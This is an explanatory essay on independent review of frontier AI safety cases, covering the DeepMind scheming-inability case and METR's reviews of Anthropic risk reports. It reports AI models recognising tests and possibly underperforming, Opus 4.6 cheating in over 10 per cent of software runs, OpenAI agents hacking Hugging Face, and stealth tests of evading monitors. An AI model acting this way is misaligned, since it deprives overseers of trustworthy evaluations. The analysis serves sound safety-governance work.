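# Independent scientific review of AI developers' safety cases before regulators rely on them

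## What is a safety case, and who writes, reviews and acts on it?

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites write them because a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence. Since 2024, AI developers and government institutes have adopted the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

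A developer knows its system better than anyone else does, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable verdict. Someone else therefore has to test the argument in its safety case, and someone with legal power has to act on it. AI policymakers have not yet settled whether an independent scientific body should do the testing before regulators rely on the safety case. Regulators of reactors, medicines, chemicals and fisheries have faced versions of this problem for decades.

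### The four parts

Much of the later work on AI safety cases takes its definition from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope describes the system, who will have access to it and the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough". The evidence consists of test results, forecasts, expert judgements and records, and the arguments explain why that evidence shows that the system meets the objectives. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, so a developer who argues badly has failed even if the system is harmless.

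The simplest AI example is the "inability" argument: the model lacks the capability to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. The scope includes a margin for growth. The developer allows for a year of gains from better prompting and better surrounding software, and for some further training, and it must write a new safety case once the model outgrows that margin. The objective is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, which the sketch turns into a yearly probability of a mass-casualty event. The argument then runs roughly like this:

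1. The developer has identified the ways in which the model could contribute to a catastrophe.
2. Each of them requires some capability above a certain level, a "red line" that the developer drew after consulting experts.
3. Tests show that the model stays below every red line, even with the margin added.
4. So the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

A report on how the developer searched for risks supports step 1, and a record of the expert consultation supports step 2. Step 3 relies on the test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who try to make the system misbehave) and a forecast of how much the model may improve after release. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that this would be good enough for a real system.

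Each step can fail on its own. Specialists use the term "defeater" for a specific doubt that would break a step if it proved true. If the model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform, step 3 fails, however careful the testers were. If the developer overlooked a route to catastrophe in step 1, the conclusion can be false even if everything the developer says about the other routes is true.

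Inability arguments also stop working once a model crosses a red line. Its developer then has to make a harder argument: that safeguards contain the model (control), that the model reliably does no harm although it could (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have judged it safe (deference). In 2024, Buhl and colleagues saw no well-established method for supporting any of these. OpenAI has already had to move on from inability arguments, at least for training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes a control argument, explaining that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment, a model's disposition to act as its makers intend, and so depends on monitoring and sealed computing environments. Reviewers of the next safety cases will probably spend most of their time on the kinds of argument with the least established methods.

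### From design rules to arguments

Britain's nuclear industry had the first formal safety cases, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases by researchers in York. Other sectors still relied on compliance with design rules. A regulator specified, for example, how thick a pipe had to be, and an inspector measured it. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s shook confidence in that approach. A company could comply with every rule without asking how its whole plant might fail. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show how it meets that goal. Britain's Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put that duty on the offshore energy industry.

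The case against fixed rules looks even stronger for frontier AI. Nobody can yet say with confidence which training methods or safeguards make a model safe, any rule would quickly become outdated, and developers have most of the expertise. Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases suit the industry, with fixed rules added for well-understood risks.

Regulating through safety cases has drawbacks. Regulators rely on judgement where they once applied rules, so their decisions become less consistent. The documents are long, technical and often partly secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to see whether the regulator read them properly. Regulators also have more room to favour industry, and a regulator that never has to specify good practice may never learn what it is. There is little empirical evidence either way on whether safety cases prevent accidents, and such evidence is hard to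 collect because disasters are rare. Most practitioners believe that safety cases work, which is some evidence in their favour, but practitioners are not neutral judges of their own methods.

### Writing, reviewing and deciding

Buhl and colleagues describe three roles in a safety case. The developer writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company tests it, and a decision-maker, such as a company's board or a regulator, acts on it. They add that a single actor, such as a regulator, sometimes both reviews the case and makes the decision.

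A reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the safety case's conclusion, while a decision-maker decides whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safeguards. Evidence alone cannot settle that second question. When one office does both jobs and issues a single verdict, outsiders cannot tell whether it found the argument sound or found it weak and accepted the risk anyway. Officials under pressure to approve have a reason to read the evidence generously, and officials who would rather refuse can present their caution as a technical finding. In nuclear licensing, regulators also commonly comment on early drafts, so the same office may advise the author, review the safety case and grant the licence.

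Having the regulator also act as reviewer has some advantages. It can demand documents, can move faster than a committee and has to answer for the result. An advisory body, meaning a standing committee or institute of scientists that gives opinions but doesn't decide, may be slow, and a minister may ignore it. But Buhl and colleagues list the expertise to review safety cases among the things that governments still have to build. A regulator that can't assess a safety case unaided will rely on someone else's assessment, and the developer's is the easiest to get. This is the best reason to ask whether independent scientists should review safety cases, and on what terms.

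### How review differs from testing and from audit

Much outside scrutiny of AI is either testing or auditing. Testers examine a model and report what it can do. Compliance auditors check whether the developer followed the law or its own safety framework, which is a company-wide policy for managing risk. Reviewers of a safety case, which concerns a single system, examine the argument it contains.

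Suppose a developer claims its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon. The tester reports that the model failed most of a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses. The auditor confirms that the company ran this test before release, as its framework promised. The reviewer asks why failure on those questions means the model could not help a determined person with some training and a few months to spare. The developer's argument can fail even if neither the test nor the audit finds a problem. Buhl and colleagues argue that a developer that shows it followed its framework must still explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

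A good reviewer will rerun a few of the tests, as a tester would, but most of the work is closer to refereeing a paper. The reviewer checks whether the assumptions in the scope are reasonable, whether the smaller claims together imply the objective, and, if the developer chose the objective, whether that choice was defensible. Feakins and colleagues give a small example of a gap that such reading can catch and more testing would not have exposed. In one published framework for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

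### Paper safety

Safety cases have long had critics. Buhl and colleagues report the complaint that they create false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. The underlying worry is confirmation bias, since a team asked to argue that its product is safe will look for reasons to believe it is. Safety engineers call one possible result "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the argument. They note a related objection from Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, who warned of the bad "epistemic effects" of safety cases and urged developers to concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

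Feakins and colleagues accept the danger and attribute much of it to timing. They argue that research on AI safety cases has concentrated on the moment of deployment, so the justification for release amounts to saying that the developer looked for problems and didn't find any. No other safety-critical industry would accept that. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made choices throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, and a bird-strike test is one step among many. An AI safety case should also begin before training. It should record each hazard and what the developer did about it, such as changing pre-training to limit knowledge useful for weapons, and it should stay in use until the developer retires the model. Buhl and colleagues had also called for a "living document", though only briefly.

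This reply is good but incomplete. Starting early lets the safety argument change the design, which is no longer possible in the week before launch. But an early start doesn't change the author's stake in the conclusion. The paper supports its argument with a worked illustration and doesn't compare safety cases that began early with ones that began late. Someone other than the author still has to look for flaws, and has much more to read when the safety case is maintained throughout the system's life.

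### The documents that AI developers write now

Few AI documents meet the full definition of a safety case. Developers have mostly published system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards. Buhl and colleagues suggest that system cards arguably already make inability arguments, but without setting out the steps. A risk report, a developer's published assessment of the risks of its models, may serve the purpose of a safety case without having its full structure. The label matters less to a reviewer than whether the developer has said what counts as safe enough and why the evidence shows that the model meets that standard. If the developer hasn't, the reviewer must first reconstruct the argument, and may end up testing one that the developer never made.

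In 2024 Buhl and colleagues advised decision-makers not to rely on AI safety cases until the methods were more robust. They still wanted developers to start writing safety cases immediately, because they thought the methods would only improve with practice.

OpenAI moved in that direction on 28 September 2026, two months after its own agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that "structured safety documentation" should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an ideal rather than a requirement, and concedes that it will be hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines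 don't cover deployment, inside or outside the company. This omission matters because the decision a regulator seems most likely to face is whether to allow a model's release.

The fullest account of review comes from *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜. After the training team finishes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. Internal oversight bodies may see the document, and auditors get enough access to verify it, though 卜 does not say whether the auditors are from outside the company.

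The dissent report is a sensible remedy for confirmation bias, but it does much less for independence, because the dissenter and the training team share an employer. The leaders who examine the case also decide whether the run goes ahead, the same overlap that Buhl and colleagues noticed in regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the guidelines would be a large advance if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubted that even then they would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. The definition supports that doubt, because a safety case has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a list of good practices can show that a developer took care without showing this.

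By mid-November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. It added that its internal Safety Advisory Group may review its safety determinations, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, each with its own focus. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. This is close to reviewing the steps of an argument. But OpenAI describes the assessments as complementing its safety cases, and someone must still judge whether the verified steps make a training run safe enough to continue. In 卜's account of the September guidelines, OpenAI's own leaders make that judgement.

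## What have outside reviews of AI safety cases found?

Few outsiders have reviewed an AI developer's safety argument in full and published the result. The main reviews published by December 2026 concern two companies. A team of safety engineers and AI specialists examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not scheme, and a Californian nonprofit has reviewed a series of Anthropic's risk reports. The nonprofit has agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. Both groups found arguments that did not fully support their conclusions.

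### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. They concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company even if it had such aims. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its deployment and can use them.
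2. Tests show that the model lacks the stealth or lacks the awareness.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined DeepMind's safety case as strictly as if a deployment decision depended on it. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

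The team followed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and testing safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each member first read the case alone and wrote down objections, to avoid influencing the others. The team then found that the case left much of its scope undefined. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether "the model" included the tools, memory and monitoring software around it. The reviewers drew their own diagram of a deployed system, with eleven components, and noted that DeepMind's tests covered one of them.

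Next they developed four pathways by which such a system might do severe harm, so that they could compare their list with DeepMind's. In two of them, a model or the staff's over-reliance on it gradually weakens the company's defences, and a later model exploits the weakness. In the other two the harm is direct, and one of these requires no bad intent. In that one, an engineer gives a coding assistant too much access, a colleague approves a change that has passed the automatic checks, and the change brings down a major service under normal load. Stealth and situational awareness might help a model cause this damage, but it could do so without either.

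Two reviewers then each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters, and afterwards criticised each other's work. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself, for instance that a model can act faster than the people overseeing it. Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind had left these unresolved without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable. In the last two stages the team weighed the test evidence and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

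### Does severe harm take exceptional stealth?

The stealth requirement in step 1 comes from an analogy with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as good as those humans at evading it. This assumes that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its support for this assumption "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of assertion.

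The reviewers then looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to a powerful system made a change without expert concealment, and the usual controls failed to stop it. A misaligned model that got one such change accepted wouldn't need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm either.

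These accidents are relevant to DeepMind's paper even though it was about scheming, because controls that miss a mistake nobody tried to hide would probably miss the same change made on purpose. DeepMind also didn't limit its main claim to scheming. It could still fairly distinguish the two cases, since a saboteur may have to look innocent in ways that a careless engineer doesn't.

Knight Capital is the weaker of the two examples. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which set the financial threshold at losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Knight lost less than half of that. CrowdStrike meets the definition. Although it doesn't show how likely a model would be to succeed, one counter-example is enough to refute step 1, which claims that something cannot happen. Without step 1, the tests in step 2 no longer support the conclusion, because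 a model could fail every stealth test and still cause severe harm. The reviewers suggested that DeepMind either lower the stealth threshold or make a stronger case for its oversight of AI agents.

### From failed tests to a safe deployment

For each claim, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This is the ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C), where E is the evidence and C the claim. The further the ratio is above 1, the stronger the support. Barrett and colleagues graded the support in words, from strong confirmation down to disconfirmation. They published no numbers because the tests overlapped and any figures would have been highly subjective.

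DeepMind had run five stealth tests. One required the model to find an opportunity for subversion, take it and remove the traces. Another required it to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both, which would be surprising if it had expert stealth on such tasks. The reviewers therefore found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably show such stealth on DeepMind's tasks. The other three tests added little. A model can fail a long strategic task because it plans badly, even if it is stealthy. In a test of whether models could sabotage human decisions, they swayed people 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection, which if anything counts against DeepMind's claim.

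Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so there were fewer distinct tests than there appeared to be. The model's failure on these nine gave moderate support to another narrow claim, that it doesn't reliably find and remove constraints of this sort.

DeepMind's tests only weakly supported the claims about deployment. They mostly examined the model alone, and the awareness tests mostly ran in a single session. A deployed model may have tools, a memory of earlier sessions, and instructions containing the facts it failed to discover in the test. The surrounding software can also chain steps that look innocent one at a time, so the model needs less stealth of its own. A model that was dangerous in deployment could therefore fail these tests too. The failures are only slightly more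 likely if the deployment claim is true than if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The possibility that the model deliberately underperformed, which DeepMind acknowledged but did not rule out, weakens the evidence in the same way.

The first counter-case builds on these points with a demanding standard from safety engineering. For systems that could cause severe harm, safety engineers typically want evidence of failure probabilities around one in a billion, and no known method establishes that through black-box testing alone. This is a good reason to distrust the words "could not", but requiring such evidence in practice would probably rule out every frontier model. The second counter-case is against relying on human oversight, since AI systems can produce more work than people can realistically check, and tired or trusting reviewers miss things. The third is that product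 tests are not enough without assurance about the organisation behind the product. For example, developers update models between major releases, and a test of one version doesn't guarantee that the next is safe.

Barrett and colleagues credit their structured method with bringing these problems to light, but its contribution is hard to separate from the reviewers' expertise because no second team reviewed the case without the method. Many of the later findings were already on the list of doubts from the first, unstructured reading, and members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more of them. The team also thought that, with closer contact, it could have rejected the case quickly on grounds it found very early and asked for the missing documents. A quick first screening by experienced readers might therefore let a regulator send back an incomplete safety case before anyone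 works on it for months.

The team couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when deploying the model or had meant it as research. If it was research, some of the criticism is harsher than the case deserves. The team also couldn't tell whether the missing hazard and risk analyses didn't exist or were unpublished. The team assessed only the published argument and did not conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The review appeared about eleven months after the case, too late to affect the model's use, since DeepMind had limited the case to Gemini 2.5 Pro and immediate successors within four months.

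### October 2025: Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic's reviewer had much better access. In August 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began reviewing Anthropic's draft assessment of the risk of "sabotage" by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) said it called the document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because it was describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it had reached a level fixed in advance.

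For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted risk report, a draft of its own internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its assessment would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would make its written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. This mattered because Anthropic's argument relied on being able to catch bad intentions in that reasoning.

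Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic had not hidden this information and seems not to have known it before METR asked. This is the clearest example so far of outside review correcting a fact that a safety argument depended on.

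METR still disagreed with parts of Anthropic's report after the revisions. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that simple thoughts, such as recognising a test, might never appear in the written reasoning. If so, the model could behave well in alignment tests because it knew they were tests. METR considered this unlikely to create much risk in a model as limited as Opus 4. It cut its list of issues from six significant and seventeen minor ones in an earlier draft to three and nine in the published version, largely because Anthropic had changed the report.

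METR assessed whether Anthropic's redactions were limited, matched the company's stated reasons, and struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether any hid something that mattered to METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified. The only important ones concerned the differences between models, including how much additional effective computing power Anthropic had used for Opus 4. METR could not directly verify that estimate and had to take it on trust. It had also planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its list of assumptions, but it managed only one interview before publication, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from sabotage was low.

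Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with the internal and external reviews, and that it had revised its threat models and changed some of its training in response. The report's writers did not accept every concern, and thought more time and discussion could have settled some of them.

### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered a more capable model. Anthropic again supplied an unredacted text and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major disagreements about the evidence.

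METR's first doubt was whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 had probably recognised some of the artificial scenarios as tests, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected its behaviour. On one internal set of long software tasks, the model cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs, probably over twice as often as its predecessor, although METR warned that the comparison wasn't rigorous. The cheating suggests that the alignment tests could have missed other bad behaviour, though it is far from a plan to cause a catastrophe. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

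The other disagreement was about Anthropic's evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and METR didn't think such a survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR said it would have been less confident in its verdict if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR accepted all five redactions in the report, though it would have worded the reason for one differently and thought Anthropic could have published part of another with little downside. In private correspondence, Anthropic resolved several objections but also disclosed that one of its experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors elsewhere in the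 report.

### May 2026: a right conclusion and an inadequate argument

Two months later, the survey became the main support for a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Many of its automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied on asking staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed it could.

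METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises this survey. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen sincere answers of that kind are as consistent with a probability of 45 per cent as with one of almost zero. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model fell into a higher risk category, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR had also found in an earlier study that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their own work.

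Five of the 16 had not chosen the lowest option at first. Three had thought the replacement likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their answers. In March, METR wrote that all five then changed their minds. By May, METR had the survey questions and more details of the follow-up, and Anthropic had told it that one of the five, whom Anthropic had counted as a "no", had never directly answered the question. METR still saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, but it could not check.

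Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for every other field. METR thought this was probably right but needed an argument. Anthropic also assumed that the danger begins when AI can do all the research. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously, and the same risks could follow.

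METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field. With only the report to go on, METR said, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Its ratings of three central claims show how the two judgements came apart:

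| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

A regulator needs separate judgements on a developer's conclusion and on the evidence for it, mainly because it has to decide before the model is released. Months of uneventful public use can reassure METR in May, but nobody has that evidence when a developer asks for permission to release a model. At that point, a regulator would have had the survey and whatever tests outsiders had run. If it read only that independent reviewers had agreed with Anthropic, it would think the company's evidence was adequate, when the reviewers had in fact found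 it inadequate and filled the gap themselves.

The judgement of the method also stays relevant for longer than the judgement of the conclusion, because Anthropic could use the same kind of survey for every model it builds. METR's agreement with the conclusion covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger one. A developer told only that reviewers agree with its conclusion has little reason to replace a method that might fail on the first model for which the answer really is "yes".

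A regulator should not hold back a model just because its developer argued badly for its safety, if outsiders have good independent reasons to trust the model. But a regulator that drops the presumption that a system is unsafe whenever reviewers have such reasons will depend on them having such reasons next time. If reviewers judge both the model's safety and the developer's argument, the regulator could allow the current model and insist on a better argument before the next one.

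METR's grading scheme makes it easy to miss when an argument doesn't support its conclusion. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion, so a failed argument can receive no critical mark if METR believes the conclusion for other reasons. METR says that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have marked some issues critical if the answers had been inadequate. A regulator that looked only at the grades would have seen nothing worse than "significant issues".

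METR examined secrecy less thoroughly than before. The section had no specific redactions to comment on, but it drew heavily on unpublished material, including the survey itself. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold that material. The review also has two versions. The original lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue, while the updated one omits it because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. In an accompanying note, METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original because it covers the report as METR received it. The original is also better for regulators, because knowing what needed correcting helps them judge how far to trust the developer's next report.

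### The reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second full Risk Report in August 2026. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence. METR then did two reviews, on very different terms.

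Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Relying only on that document ruled out the kind of questioning that had exposed the mistake about training pressure a year earlier.

The second review went deeper than any before it. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive internal data with METR for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,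 research group says* adds that METR had access to company data for about eleven weeks and interviewed employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

METR again endorsed the overall level of risk but had a serious complaint about the document. In May, the complaint was that Anthropic's evidence was too weak. In November, METR had much better evidence, but the public could not see most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.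 It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A second reader would be most useful for evidence of this kind.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In his reply, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a further report by Anthropic on its pace of progress. His concern about helping other companies go faster is serious, because publishing the evidence might increase the risk under review, but it doesn't apply to a regulator that can read the evidence in confidence.

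### Who asked for the reviews

No regulator commissioned any of these reviews. Barrett's team chose a published case to experiment on, and Anthropic invited METR. The blogger Zvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not done so. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 mentions the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as a tester of earlier models, not as a reviewer of the argument.

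AI developers have recently offered outside reviewers a larger role and more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR wrote the risk assessment itself instead of commenting on a developer's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space, access to internal tools and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

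Outside reviews still depend on the developer's consent. DeepMind had no duty to give Barrett's team a system description, and the team reviewed the case without one. Anthropic answered most of METR's questions and changed its reports in response, which is to its credit, but a regulator can't be sure that other developers will do the same.

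## Which parts of a safety case are value judgements, and what should a reviewer do with them?

Before Barrett's team could test DeepMind's safety case, it had to decide how much damage counts as "severe harm", because DeepMind hadn't said. That decision is a value judgement. It depends on what people care about and how much, so evidence alone cannot settle it. The same is true of any claim about what is acceptable, serious or worthwhile. Safety cases contain a lot of these claims, and many look like findings.

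### Sorting the claims

Some claims in a safety case are findings that anyone with the records can check, such as the claim that a model failed 48 of 50 hacking tasks. Others are value judgements, such as the claim that society should tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths. Most claims that matter to a regulator mix the two. When a developer says the remaining risk is "low", it combines an estimate of a probability with an opinion about which probabilities count as low.

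To separate the parts, a reviewer can imagine two people who agree about all the evidence and ask what they could still disagree about.

| Claim in a safety case | What evidence can settle | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed 48 of 50 hacking tasks | Whether it did | Nothing |
| The model stays below every red line | The test scores | Where to draw the lines, and how sure to be of the scores |
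| The model could not cause severe harm | Which accidents are possible, and how large | How much harm is severe, and whose losses count |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The size of the risk, if anyone can estimate it | Whether the benefit justifies it, and whether it falls on the right people |

Safety cases need value judgements, since nobody can define "safe enough" without them. A value judgement becomes a problem when it is unsupported, meaning that the document relies on it without stating it, giving reasons for it or naming who had authority to make it. A developer that writes "we count losses above $1 billion as severe, because the regulator's guidance does" has supported its judgement, even if the reviewers would have picked another figure.

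### The same evidence, opposite decisions

A decision can depend heavily on such a figure, as simple arithmetic shows. Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) sets out the Bayes criterion, a standard rule for rational choice. For each action, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the action with the highest total.

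Suppose approving an AI system brings a benefit B, its failure would cause harm H, and the probability of failure is p. Refusal brings neither the benefit nor the harm. Approval is then worth B − pH on average, which is positive only if p is below B/H.

Suppose the benefit, B, is $1 billion and the probability of failure, p, is 0.5 per cent. If the harm from failure, H, is $100 billion, the expected loss is $0.5 billion, which is less than the benefit, so the rule favours approval. If H is $1,000 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion and the rule favours refusal, even though the test results are the same. The decision changes from approval to refusal when H passes $200 billion, and much of any disagreement about H will be about how to value deaths, lost trust or irreversible damage.

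The sum also treats everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. Suppose the developer keeps the whole $1 billion and would go bankrupt after paying the first $10 billion of a $1,000 billion loss. For the developer, H is $10 billion, so by this sum it should go ahead at any probability of failure below 10 per cent. For society, the limit is 0.1 per cent. A developer that writes "the benefits outweigh the risks" may therefore be sincere, and may even be right about its own benefits and risks.

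Some people would reject the rule altogether. They might think it wrong to expose strangers to a catastrophe for other people's profit, whatever the average is. Better data about the model won't resolve that disagreement either.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Testing alone cannot show that the risk of a rare disaster is low enough to be negligible whatever one's values, so a developer cannot avoid these arguments just by testing more thoroughly.

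If a system fails each trial with probability p, the chance that it passes all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials with no failures, the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence is the value that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. This is about 3 per cent after a hundred trials with no failures, and about 0.3 per cent after a thousand.

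Buhl and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that a risk is unacceptable if the probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million a year or higher. Even if each trial represented a full year of deployment, a developer would need 30 million trials without a failure to show that the risk was below this threshold. A thousand such trials would only give an upper bound on the risk that is 30,000 times the threshold. Tests usually cover a single task rather than a year of use. If the deployed model had a million chances a year to cause the disaster, the probability on each occasion would have to be below one in ten trillion, and the developer would need 30 trillion trials without a failure.

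All this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, an assumption that fails if the model can recognise a test.

A developer can therefore show that it meets such a threshold only by combining several probabilities. Suppose someone makes a serious attempt to misuse the model once in ten years, the model gives dangerous help in one attempt in a thousand, and a separate monitor misses one such case in a thousand. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in ten million a year. About 3,000 trials without a failure could support each of the last two figures, which is feasible. But the multiplication holds only if the model and the monitor fail independently. If half the attacks that get past the model also get past the monitor, the risk is 500 times higher. Testing the two safeguards separately would not reveal this, so a reviewer has to judge how much evidence of independence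 to demand.

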